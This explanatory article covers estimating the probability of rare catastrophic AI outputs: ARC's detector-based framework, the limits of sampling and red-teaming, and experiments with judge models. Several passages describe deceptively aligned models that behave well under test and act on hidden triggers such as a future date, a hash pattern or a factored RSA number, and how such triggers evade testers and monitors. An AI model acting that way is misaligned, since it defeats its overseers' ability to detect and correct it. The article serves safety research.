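# How estimates of rare AI catastrophes depend on the catastrophe detector

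## Rare failures and why testing misses them

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a kind of output that is too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) stated the problem formally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and tried several methods on small language models, which are programs that continue a text one word or word fragment at a time. The problem matters to AI safety because some of the outputs developers most want to prevent may occur only once in many millions of uses.

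To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, researchers first have to define what counts as one. They usually do this with a second program, a catastrophe detector, which labels the model's output 1 (catastrophic) or 0 (not catastrophic). They then estimate the probability that the label is 1. How close this is to the probability of a real catastrophe depends on the detector, since it may miss some kinds of harm or the model may be able to deceive it.

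*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard illustration. ARC is a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human interests. The essay describes a powerful AI assistant for engineers, M. An engineer gives M a project description, x, and M replies with a suggested action, y = M(x). The project descriptions come from a distribution, D, which specifies how probable each description is. The developers want M to help with all sorts of projects, but it must never suggest an action that results in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

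ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but ARC classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable rather than catastrophic. Developers can tolerate a low rate of ordinary faults and repair the system as cases come in. They can't do this with catastrophes, because even one is unacceptable under this definition.

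### What a clean test record allows

Testers can estimate how often M fails by running it many times and counting the failures. Suppose M fails with probability p on an input from D, and testers run it on n independent inputs. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

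Ten thousand clean tests allow a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A model that fails on one in 10 million inputs has a 99.9% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, but over a billion uses it will fail about 100 times. Testers would need about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure beforehand. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reports that certifying with 95% confidence, by sampling alone, that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs with no failures.

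A clean record gives almost no guidance on how far the true rate lies below the bound. When the rate is much smaller than 1/n, the sample average is nearly always zero, so, as Wu and Hilton point out, it cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p, and calculates how far 520 harmless answers should shift the odds between them. (AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) If p is 1 in 100, the odds on the riskier hypothesis fall by a factor of about fourteen. If p is 1 in 1,000, they fall only to 0.77 of their original value, and if p is 1 in 100,000 they hardly move. Kaur writes from a company's research lab, but anyone can repeat the calculation. On these figures, a benchmark of this size is quite good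 evidence about common harms and close to worthless for very rare ones. Kaur does not claim to know which real harms are that rare.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. This difference in scale is enough for testing to miss a failure, even if the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. The distributions usually differ too, since deployed models receive more varied inputs than testers give them, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) observes.

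OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a much larger test, which takes past conversations, removes the older model's reply and has the new model answer in its place. Across about 1.3 million conversations and several releases, the method's predictions of how often a model would misbehave were off by a median factor of 1.5. That is impressive for behaviours common enough to count, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a run of a million.

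Testers can learn more from a sample than how many failures it contains. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives the bad output, which may be small but positive even if the model refuses nearly every time. They fit a line to how the ten highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries, then extend the line to a larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, their forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would take six. Extending the line also assumes that the trend continues smoothly beyond the data. A model with a sharp hidden trigger would break that assumption, because its answers to ordinary queries would contain no trace of what it does when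 triggered.

### Adversarial training

Testers can search for failures that are too rare to find by chance. In adversarial training, a group called a red team looks for inputs that make the model produce bad outputs. The developers train the model until those inputs no longer do so, and the red team searches again. Wu and Hilton describe this as the most common remedy for very bad outputs on very rare inputs.

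Developers train the model on the bad inputs a red team finds, so if the red team finds none, they have nothing to train on. Finding one failure is also not the same as estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions.

The red team also can't be confident that it has found the failures others will find. Users may accidentally enter inputs that it never considered. Others will search for failures on purpose and with more resources, and ARC notes that people often jailbreak AI systems (bypass their safeguards with specially written prompts) soon after release, despite the developers' efforts. According to Wu and Hilton, training against one kind of search gives only weak protection against another. They stress that a change in the inputs, especially one chosen by an adversary, can make a very rare failure much more likely. A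 failure rate of one in 10 million on ordinary project descriptions therefore gives little reassurance if someone has found a description that triggers the failure.

### Deceptive alignment

ARC considers it particularly dangerous when a model works against testers' search for its faults. A model with harmful aims might have reason to hide them during training, when its developers would correct them, and to act on them later. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned. It behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested.

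In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that infers the current year each time it receives an input. If the year is earlier than 2032, it behaves exactly as its developers wish, and from 2032 on it does something completely different. To catch this by testing, a red team would have to make the model infer that 2032 had arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles would probably not be enough, because an intelligent model would detect inconsistencies between the articles and infer that it was being tested. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash would be even harder to find. A hash function turns any input into a string of digits. Computing the string is quick, but finding an input that gives a particular kind of string can be prohibitively slow. If a model misbehaved only on inputs whose hash was a long string of zeros, it could check for the trigger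 at once, while the red team might never find such an input.

Some evidence suggests that current models can tell tests from real use, though this does not show that any of them has hidden aims. When OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled almost 100% of the traditional test material as evaluation, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed conversations. Realistic tests therefore seem to remove most of the clues. However, they don't make rare failures easier to catch, and a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave would also pass them.

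ARC argues that rare failures might reveal a deceptive model. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will presumably make an occasional mistake and act on its real aims when it meant to hide them. These mistakes may be far too rare for a red team to see one. A benign model would hardly ever do anything catastrophic, because catastrophic actions are highly complex and a system does not hit on one by accident. The deceptive model's rate of catastrophic actions should therefore be much higher than the benign model's, even if both are tiny, so even a rough estimate could tell the two apart.

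A deceptive model need not recognise tests. ARC adds that it could act on its aims at random with some small constant probability, since a model usually spends far more time in use than in training. As an invented example, suppose that training covers 10 million inputs and deployment 10 billion. A model that acts on its aims once in a billion inputs has about a 1% chance of exposing itself in training, and would act about ten times in deployment.

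### Estimating the rate without an example

In 2024, ARC proposed estimating how often M behaves catastrophically without finding any input on which it does so. Researchers would treat the model and the detector as a single network and derive the probability from its structure, instead of waiting for a bad output to appear in a sample. Developers would then train M to reduce that probability, much as in adversarial training, but without needing a known bad input.

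This makes the red team's task easier in the 2032 example. Hilton suggests that a team unable to write a convincing article from the future could leave blanks for details it does not know, such as the president's name, and fill them at random. With enough variation, a tiny share of the articles might be realistic enough to set off the bad behaviour. Sampling would almost certainly miss that share, but a good enough estimator could detect it, perhaps by identifying several internal checks on the date that would together set off the behaviour.

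The methods have so far fallen short of this goal. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that the Alignment Research Center's technique beat plain sampling on small language models but did not beat methods that search for bad inputs, although searching still fails in some theoretical cases. A year after those experiments, Hilton still considered the search-based methods to be ahead.

Every such estimate depends on the chosen input distribution D. The same model M might have a negligible catastrophe rate on the project descriptions that engineers sent last year and a considerable one on descriptions that a red team wrote to provoke a catastrophe. ARC treats a red team's way of inventing inputs as a distribution too, so one can ask how likely the team is to find a catastrophic input even if it never has. Widening D brings in more of the dangerous inputs. The uniform distribution over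 all possible inputs contains all of them, but it consists mostly of inputs no user would ever send.

No choice of D removes the difficulty completely. A deceptive model might expect to meet a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it thinks someone will eventually solve. ARC concedes that if testers cannot produce that input, they cannot determine whether the model would act on it. An audience member asked Hilton why the rate on an ordinary distribution should tell us about an adversarial one. He replied that adversarial training has the same problem, because testers must think up plausible situations there too, but said he was not sure that this was a very good answer.

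### Two conditions on the detector

Besides M and D, the estimate needs the catastrophe detector, C, and ARC places two conditions on it. C should have a reasonable chance of catching everything M might output that people would consider a catastrophe, and it should be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, because a detector that flags every output meets the first and one that flags nothing meets the second. Meeting both with the same program is difficult for outputs as complicated as engineering plans.

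The choice of detector also determines what testers count. Kaur notes that in ordinary safety tests, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers gives a higher harm rate for the same model.

For the engineering assistant, ARC assumes a detector C that meets both conditions. In an appendix, it writes that it does not currently know how to build one and sketches a design in which a weaker, trusted AI system examines M's suggestions. ARC had not prioritized better detectors, because it thought it was more likely to fail at finding estimation methods than at finding a specification of catastrophe worth estimating.

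## The quantity being estimated: how often a detector flags a model's outputs

The Alignment Research Center writes the model M and the detector C as a single function, C(M(x)), which equals 1 exactly when the detector flags M's output on the input x. If C is also a neural network, this function is a longer neural network, with M as its first part and C as its last.

The flagged probability, P(F), is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. Because C(M(x)) is always 0 or 1, P(F) is also its average value over D. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but Hilton points out that M can still be treated as a fixed function if the random choices are counted as part of the input. The detector may also need to see the input to judge the output. For example, a plan for draining a reservoir may be safe or disastrous depending on what lies downstream, and perhaps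 only the project description in the input mentions that. ARC allows for this by passing x to C along with M(x), which doesn't change the mathematics in any important way.

### Flagged outputs and catastrophic outputs

The developers of the engineering assistant care about a different number, the true catastrophe probability P(H), which is the probability that M's output really is catastrophic. Exactly two things can separate it from P(F):

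P(F) = P(H) + P(flagged but harmless) − P(catastrophic but not flagged)

The two error terms can cancel. Suppose five outputs in every billion are catastrophic, and the detector catches two of them and also flags three harmless ones. P(F) and P(H) are then both five in a billion, although the detector has missed most of the catastrophes. Even an exact estimate of P(F) gives no information about either error term, because the estimator uses only C's labels.

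Accepting this gap gives ARC a question with one correct answer. Once the weights of M and C are fixed and D is precisely defined, P(F) is a definite number, even if computing it is infeasible. Researchers can therefore test an estimator that uses little compute by choosing an event just common enough to count with an enormous sample, then comparing the estimate with the count. ARC contrasts this with another of its problems, determining whether a diamond is still in a vault that an AI system guards. "Diamond" is an informal concept, so no formula gives the right answer. "Large-scale harm" is also informal, but with a detector, researchers deal with the informal concept only when they build C. Estimating P(F) is then a mathematical problem.

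When Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posted the essay on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, one commenter objected to ARC's choice of event. The commenter argued that tail risk is probably not a yes-or-no matter, and that a more general framework would apply to many more AI systems than those that might design doomsday machines. This is a fair point about ordinary faults, where the size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. It is less damaging to the formal setup, because researchers could score outputs by severity and estimate the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds, with one detector for each. ARC's later post *Competing with sampling* also mentions a detector that outputs a probability of catastrophe, and uses 0 and 1 only to keep the exposition simple.

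### Passing a distribution through both networks

Researchers deduce a mechanistic estimate from the structure of the composed function. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a function on strings of n bits. Suppose a simple analysis of the function suggests an average output of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that an estimator tries. A sampling method would give an average of about 1, because it treats the hundred inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the 1s and so keeps the estimate of 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked.

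Sampling looks much more sensible in this case. If the function returns 1 everywhere, ARC believes a short explanation of that fact exists, but the mechanistic estimator can't answer 1 until someone gives it the explanation. ARC accepts this limitation because it expects an estimator that uses explanations to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure.

The 2024 essay describes a simple family of mechanistic methods. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (the activations) into another. When the input varies according to D, the activations at each layer vary too, and so does the final 0 or 1. The method follows an approximate description of this variation from one end of the composed function to the other:

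1. Choose a kind of distribution simple enough to write down, such as a multivariate Gaussian, which needs only an average for each activation and a covariance for each pair.
2. Describe the inputs from D with a distribution of this kind.
3. Work out what the first layer does to that distribution, and replace the result with the distribution of the chosen kind that fits it best.
4. Repeat this for each remaining layer of M and then for each layer of C.
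5. Read off the probability that the last description gives to the output 1.

The method treats M's output as one more set of activations, so it needs no special step between M and C. Ordinary testing is a special case in which the inputs are described by a list of examples. The method then runs each example through the network, and the answer is exact for that list. However, the answer is zero unless the list contains a catastrophic input, and ARC wants to avoid this problem. A Gaussian, by contrast, gives some probability to inputs that nobody has listed.

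The drawback is that the method approximates at every layer. A layer usually contains a non-linear step, and applying one to a Gaussian generally gives a distribution that is no longer Gaussian. ARC's version replaces that distribution with a Gaussian that has the same average and covariance. By a standard theorem, this is the closest Gaussian as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

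Even the closest Gaussian can give a very bad estimate of how likely a rare event is. For example, suppose a network has a single number in each layer, and its input x follows a Gaussian with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Let M replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, which is the most familiar non-linear step in neural networks. Let C flag any result above 4. The true P(F) is the chance that x exceeds 4, about 3 in 100,000. M's output has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a Gaussian with those values has only about a 3.5 in 10 billion chance of exceeding 4. After one layer, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 90,000.

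Hilton's team ran into this problem when they modelled the scores that a small language model assigns to possible next words as Gaussian. The Gaussian fitted the body of the distribution well enough but not the tails, which matter for low probabilities.

ARC also sketches a richer description, in which the activations at each layer are a sum of independent features that switch on with different strengths. Interpretability researchers extract such features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features. These are normally trained on samples, which will contain no catastrophic inputs if those inputs are rare enough. ARC's variant calculates the training objective from the previous layer's description instead, so it could in principle account for events that no sample contains. However, the objective still rewards a good fit on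 average, so the method could leave out features that matter mainly for catastrophes. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might reveal a lot about the chance of catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical behaviour. ARC lists finding a better objective among the main open questions.

### Three conditions at one in a million

*Competing with sampling* shows how much structural knowledge could reduce the work of estimating P(F). Suppose researchers find that C flags an output exactly when three conditions all hold, and learn from the structure of M and D that the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. P(F) is then the product of the three conditions' probabilities. If each condition holds for one output in a million, P(F) is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸.

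Plain sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Researchers who know the structure can measure each condition separately with about a million runs, or about 3 million in all. This gives a rough answer, since a million runs will produce one hit on average and none 37% of the time. With a hundred million runs per condition, they could estimate each frequency to within about 10%, still using less than a billionth of the runs that plain sampling would take.

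This calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, P(F) is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by twelve orders of magnitude. The separate frequencies are compatible with any value of P(F) from zero, if the conditions never all occur together, up to 10⁻⁶.

A much weaker dependence would also ruin the estimate and be hard to notice. Suppose M has a hidden trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs and makes all three conditions hold, and that the conditions are otherwise independent. Each condition still holds about once in a million inputs, because the trigger adds only a thousandth to its rate. But the true P(F) is now about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Researchers would need around a billion runs to see the conditions coincide, and they adopted the method to avoid sampling on that scale. They would instead have to find the trigger in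 the network's structure.

ARC calls its example simplistic and does not claim that the conditions in a real detector would be independent. In the example, the researchers have learned that the conditions are independent by examining the networks. This shows what an estimator could gain from a correct explanation, but not how anyone would know that the explanation is correct. The 2024 essay has a similar example with more conditions. C flags an action that is too large in 20 directions at once in some internal representation, and M has a feature behind each direction that is active one time in a hundred. Assuming independence, the estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰. If a single cause switched on all 20 features, the right answer would be one in a hundred.

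A deceptive model's decision to act on its aims would be this kind of common cause, because it would produce all the features of the harmful plan together. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's essay, one reader described a model that plans to misbehave once someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. To avoid being fooled, the model runs N separate checks on whether the number has been factored. If it has, all the checks succeed for the same reason. An estimator that treats the checks as independent will give a probability that is too low by a factor that grows exponentially with N. With ten checks that each succeed one time in a hundred, it would give 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻². The reader expected the pattern to be quite common in networks, since it arises whenever a network combines several pieces of evidence about one underlying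 fact.

Ignoring dependence can also make an estimate too high. The same reader imagined a model that is willing to write fake bioweapon instructions for a science fiction story but never provides real ones. Multiplying how often the model writes such instructions by how often its answers are technically accurate would give a risk that doesn't exist. ARC agreed with the reader's account and replied that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped", though it had other approaches in mind if this one failed.

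### When two layers do the same computation

The error in the three-condition example comes from a false assumption about the world the networks model. Layer-by-layer estimation can also go wrong by losing information. The 2024 essay demonstrates this with a function h that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern so complicated that it looks random. The first layer of a two-layer network takes x and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again from x, compares it with the value it received, and outputs 1 if they match.

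The two values of h(x) always match, so the network always outputs 1. After the first layer, the estimator's description contains x and a bit that is 1 half of the time, but no connection between them, because h is too complicated for the description to capture. When the second layer computes h(x) again, the estimator treats the result as a new, independent coin flip. Two independent coin flips agree half of the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

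A careful detector will often contain this arrangement. The obvious way to check a plan from a more capable model is to recompute a quantity, such as a load or the boiling point of a mixture, and compare it with the plan's figure, so C repeats a calculation that M has already done. Suppose that M's figures are always right and that C flags any plan with a mismatch. The true P(F) is zero, but an estimator that treats each comparison as a coin flip will give a plan with ten checks a 99.9% chance of a flag. If C instead flags a plan only when 20 separate comparisons all agree, it will always flag the plan, but the same estimator could give a probability of one in a million.

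ARC would address this by describing the activations of all layers together. The estimator could then account for both layers performing the same computation, treat h(x) as one coin flip that both depend on, and get the right answer. A forum reader doubted that this was feasible, since tracking even the correlations between pairs of layers would take computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of weights in M, and C is probably much larger than M. ARC answered that some of these correlations were selected by training, while others arose more or less by chance. An estimator would need to track only the first group, which ARC hopes would take about as much computation as training.

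If a description of all layers together gives probability to sets of activations that no real input could produce, it will predict that some consistency checks fail when they never do. If it is restricted to sets that real inputs produce, it amounts to a distribution over real inputs, and its estimate can be above zero only if that distribution includes a catastrophic input.

ARC illustrates the second case with a function on N possible inputs. The function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), but a restricted description would nearly always have to give 0 because the estimator has no way to find the special input. ARC concludes that an estimator should probably work from general properties of the activations, such as averages and correlations, without committing to any full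 distribution that has them. The layer-by-layer method is therefore just an illustration, and the essay calls the framework "fundamentally flawed".

### How accurate the estimate has to be

ARC notes that estimating P(F) accurately for every network is at least NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in all cases. One alternative is to compute a guaranteed upper bound. Researchers who certify image classifiers against small changes to a picture do this by passing a range of possible values through the network. The range widens quickly from layer to layer because it must allow for every combination of values, however unlikely. When a forum reader asked why ARC expected to do better, given how weak such guarantees tend to be, ARC replied that it wants a best guess. A best guess need not widen in this way, but it comes with no guarantee, and ARC acknowledged the problem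 of knowing whether its guesses are at all reasonable.

ARC has since proposed a standard for judging mechanistic estimators, called the matching sampling principle. A sampler that runs a network k times has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the network's output divided by k. The principle is a conjecture that, for any network, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same computing time if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights and need not make sense to a human. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling because some networks contain randomness that no structure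 explains. It expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but in 2025 Hilton said that ARC had not shown this for realistic language models.

The principle as stated draws its inputs uniformly at random, while P(F) depends on D. *Where did D go*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this loses something important. In ARC's motivating scheme, D is an adversary that the developers train to find the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe, but the formal statement replaces it with a fixed, uniform distribution. A model could still exploit any difference between the test inputs and the real ones, such as a sensor that reports four significant figures in use but only three in testing.

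ARC answers, in a footnote to *Competing with sampling*, that a generative model can be put in front of the network to turn uniform random bits into realistic inputs. The composed function then consists of the generator, M and C, and uniform bits produce whatever distribution the generator has learned. *Where did D go* replies that this only moves the gap elsewhere. That criticism seems right about what the principle guarantees, since the principle doesn't ensure that the generator resembles the real world. It is less of a problem for the definition of P(F), which was always relative to a chosen D.

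David Matolcsi, who took part in the research behind the 2024 essay, has raised a practical objection to the generator. Developers train it on real-world data, so an estimator meant to explain the whole chain may use much of its compute explaining why the generator produces the text it does. M can do its job without that explanation, and the extra work could make the estimator require much more compute than M.

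### Detectors that reason at length and use tools

The methods described so far need a detector with weights and a fixed number of layers. The Alignment Research Center's essay outlines a more elaborate detector, in which a weaker, trusted model would have more time than M so that it could examine every part of a plan. It would ask M what each part is for and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It could also run its own experiments to test M's claims, and it might flag any part it didn't understand. The 2025 post similarly describes a hypothetical system of several GPT-5s that deliberate together and investigate the model.

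A second reader in the comments saw a dilemma in this. If the detector is a single neural network that answers in one pass, it can't question M or run experiments, and simply running the weaker model as a monitor would solve most of the same problems. If the detector does all of these things, ARC's methods no longer handle it. ARC replied that real detectors would probably combine neural networks with other resources, such as scientific literature and Python programs. It added that a network reasoning step by step in words could do everything on the list except the experiments, but did not say how well.

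Reasoning in words makes the composed function much deeper. A language model runs all its layers again for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a detector with 100 layers that reasons for 10,000 tokens has the depth of a network with a million layers. The model also picks one continuation at each token, so a tiny change in the activations can send the rest of the reasoning down another path, and a Gaussian describes such jumps badly.

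The second reader was also unsure what a good estimate would have to capture. A useful detector will sometimes detect warning signs in a harmless plan, process them further, and classify the plan as harmless. To estimate P(F) correctly, a method would have to deduce that the detector's reasoning always ends this way. Checking that certain activations stay out of a dangerous region isn't enough.

ARC thought the gap between one pass and a long chain of reasoning was probably not that bad. It expected even a single pass to require an estimator that can handle the abstract concepts the network uses, and thought long reasoning would require something similar. The first reader worried that errors would build up over so many layers. ARC replied that models do not generally get worse as their reasoning gets longer, so something must keep the computation stable, and a good estimator would have to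 capture it. This argument gives a reason to think a method could exist but doesn't supply one, and the Gaussian example above loses most of the tail in a single layer.

A separate question is whether P(F) is still a mathematical quantity when a model uses tools. It is when the tool is a Python program, because the program's output follows from its code and input, just as a network's output follows from its weights. Hilton accepted in his talk that the approach would have to cover models that sample their own text, call a Python program and read the result. He agreed that this sounds "kind of scarily ambitious", and said it was one reason ARC studies the problem for formal systems in general.

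Searching the web is different, because the result depends on what other people have published by that day, which no set of weights contains. Matolcsi pointed out that if M is an AI agent that sometimes uses Google or interacts with humans, its behaviour cannot be reduced to a formal statement. The same reasoning applies to C. A detector that calls a structural engineer may well be better than one that doesn't, but the engineer is then part of the composed function, and nobody can propagate a distribution through a person.

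P(F) still has a meaning in such a case. It is how often this detector would flag M's outputs, with the web and the engineer as they are. Researchers could estimate it by sampling, within the usual limits, but they couldn't deduce it. It might also change from week to week even if M, C and D stayed the same.

Developers could restore a formal target by replacing the outside resource with a model of it. ARC suggested something like this for Python in the comments, where the estimator would use the model's own expectations about what a program will return. For the web or a human expert, developers could train a network to imitate the answers. At best, the estimate would then be exact for a detector that consults the imitation, which could flag outputs with a different probability than the real detector. The difference would matter most for unusual questions about unusual plans, where the imitation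 has the least training data and a catastrophe is perhaps most likely.

Developers therefore have to choose between simple detectors and more capable ones. A small fixed network gives a P(F) that researchers can define exactly and might one day deduce, but it is unlikely to recognise a subtly dangerous engineering plan. A system that reads the literature, runs tests and asks people has a better chance of bringing P(F) close to P(H), but it is the hardest kind to write down as a function. Hilton called estimating the probability of a well-defined event the challenging core of the problem, and said that even a complete solution would not settle how to define the catastrophe.

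## What has served as the detector in experiments

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a model would output a particular token next. They chose the token in advance, so they did not have to define a catastrophe. Their detector only had to compare two tokens. It never missed the event or flagged anything else, so any error in an estimate came from the estimator.

The models were transformers, the usual kind of language model, with one, two or four layers. Their inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, random Spanish words, and Python code tokens followed by a colon. Each model always output its highest-scoring token, so the input fully determined the output.

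Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities of tokens. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually miss a given target token. The measured probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

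### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers draw inputs from a different distribution, q, under which the event is more common. To correct for the change, they count each input that causes the event as p(x)/q(x) of a hit, where p(x) is its probability under D. If q makes an input 1,000 times as probable as D does, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The average is correct in expectation as long as q gives some probability to every input that can cause the event, but the estimate is zero if none of the sampled inputs causes it.

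Wu and Hilton built two versions. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, based on how much the token raises the target's score on average. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scores highly. It can therefore account for combinations of tokens, as when a target scores highly only if the last two input tokens match. They adapted the random walk from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. Any method of finding bad inputs can become an estimator in this way if researchers can compute the weights.

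### Activation extrapolation

In activation extrapolation, researchers fit a simple distribution to a model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then estimate the probability of the event from the distribution's tail, without needing an example of the event.

Wu and Hilton's simpler version treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as Gaussian. The other version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations just before the output into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It assumes that the parts are independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. About 65,000 runs then give about 4.3 billion artificial activations.

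QLD helps most when both parts contribute equally to the event. If the event occurs only when the sum of the two is very large, the number of runs needed to see an event of probability p can fall from about 1/p to about 1/√p. For a one-in-100-million event, it can fall from about 100 million runs to about 10,000. If the event depends on one part alone, recombining the parts doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

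### Results with an exact detector

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
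| Gaussian fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling beat activation extrapolation at every model size, and both beat plain sampling, although the Gaussian fit barely did. There were exceptions on individual distributions, such as Spanish words in the one-layer model, where QLD had the lowest loss. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling, because more data could not correct its assumption that the two parts are independent.

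They remained more interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever the search for a bad input fails. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for an input with a particular hash is hopeless, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The scores also depend on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* criticises this step and proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalise an underestimate than an overestimate.

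The same paper tests a new estimator on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The estimator fits a distribution to the activations, draws from it, and keeps the draws in which the target token comes closest to ranking first. It then varies these draws and repeats the selection until the target ranks first. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is, even when the detector is perfect. For catastrophes, an underestimate is presumably worse, which favours QLD over the less biased method.

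Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their event is unrealistic, since developers worried about a single token could filter it out. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests how to define more complicated events formally. To estimate how often M writes buggy code, for instance, researchers could give its code to GPT-4, ask whether the code contains bugs, and count the event as having occurred if GPT-4 ends its answer with "YES". This event is well defined, but its probability is close to that of buggy code only if GPT-4 is good at finding bugs.

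### Language models that judge harm

Several later experiments use a language model, called a judge, as the detector. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's answer to a fixed query is harmful. The model samples its words at random, so D in effect consists of that one query and the model's random choices.

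Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to test five models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. The detector, a small language model fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, the detector flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, the detector flagged at least one answer to 74.0% of them. The share of requests with a flagged answer rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

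These percentages are sensitive to false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model refused every time. False alarms at that rate can't explain all the results. Olmo-3-7B had no flagged answers to about 82% of the requests, so if its false-alarm rate was the same for every request, it was at most about one in 50,000. The rate may differ between models and requests, though, and Angell and colleagues didn't measure it.

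In one example, a user asks how to make a convincing fake ID. Llama-3.1-8B offers "general information", notes that making one is illegal, and begins a list of steps. The detector scores this answer 0.75, just enough to count as harmful, so a stricter threshold of 1 would exclude it.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

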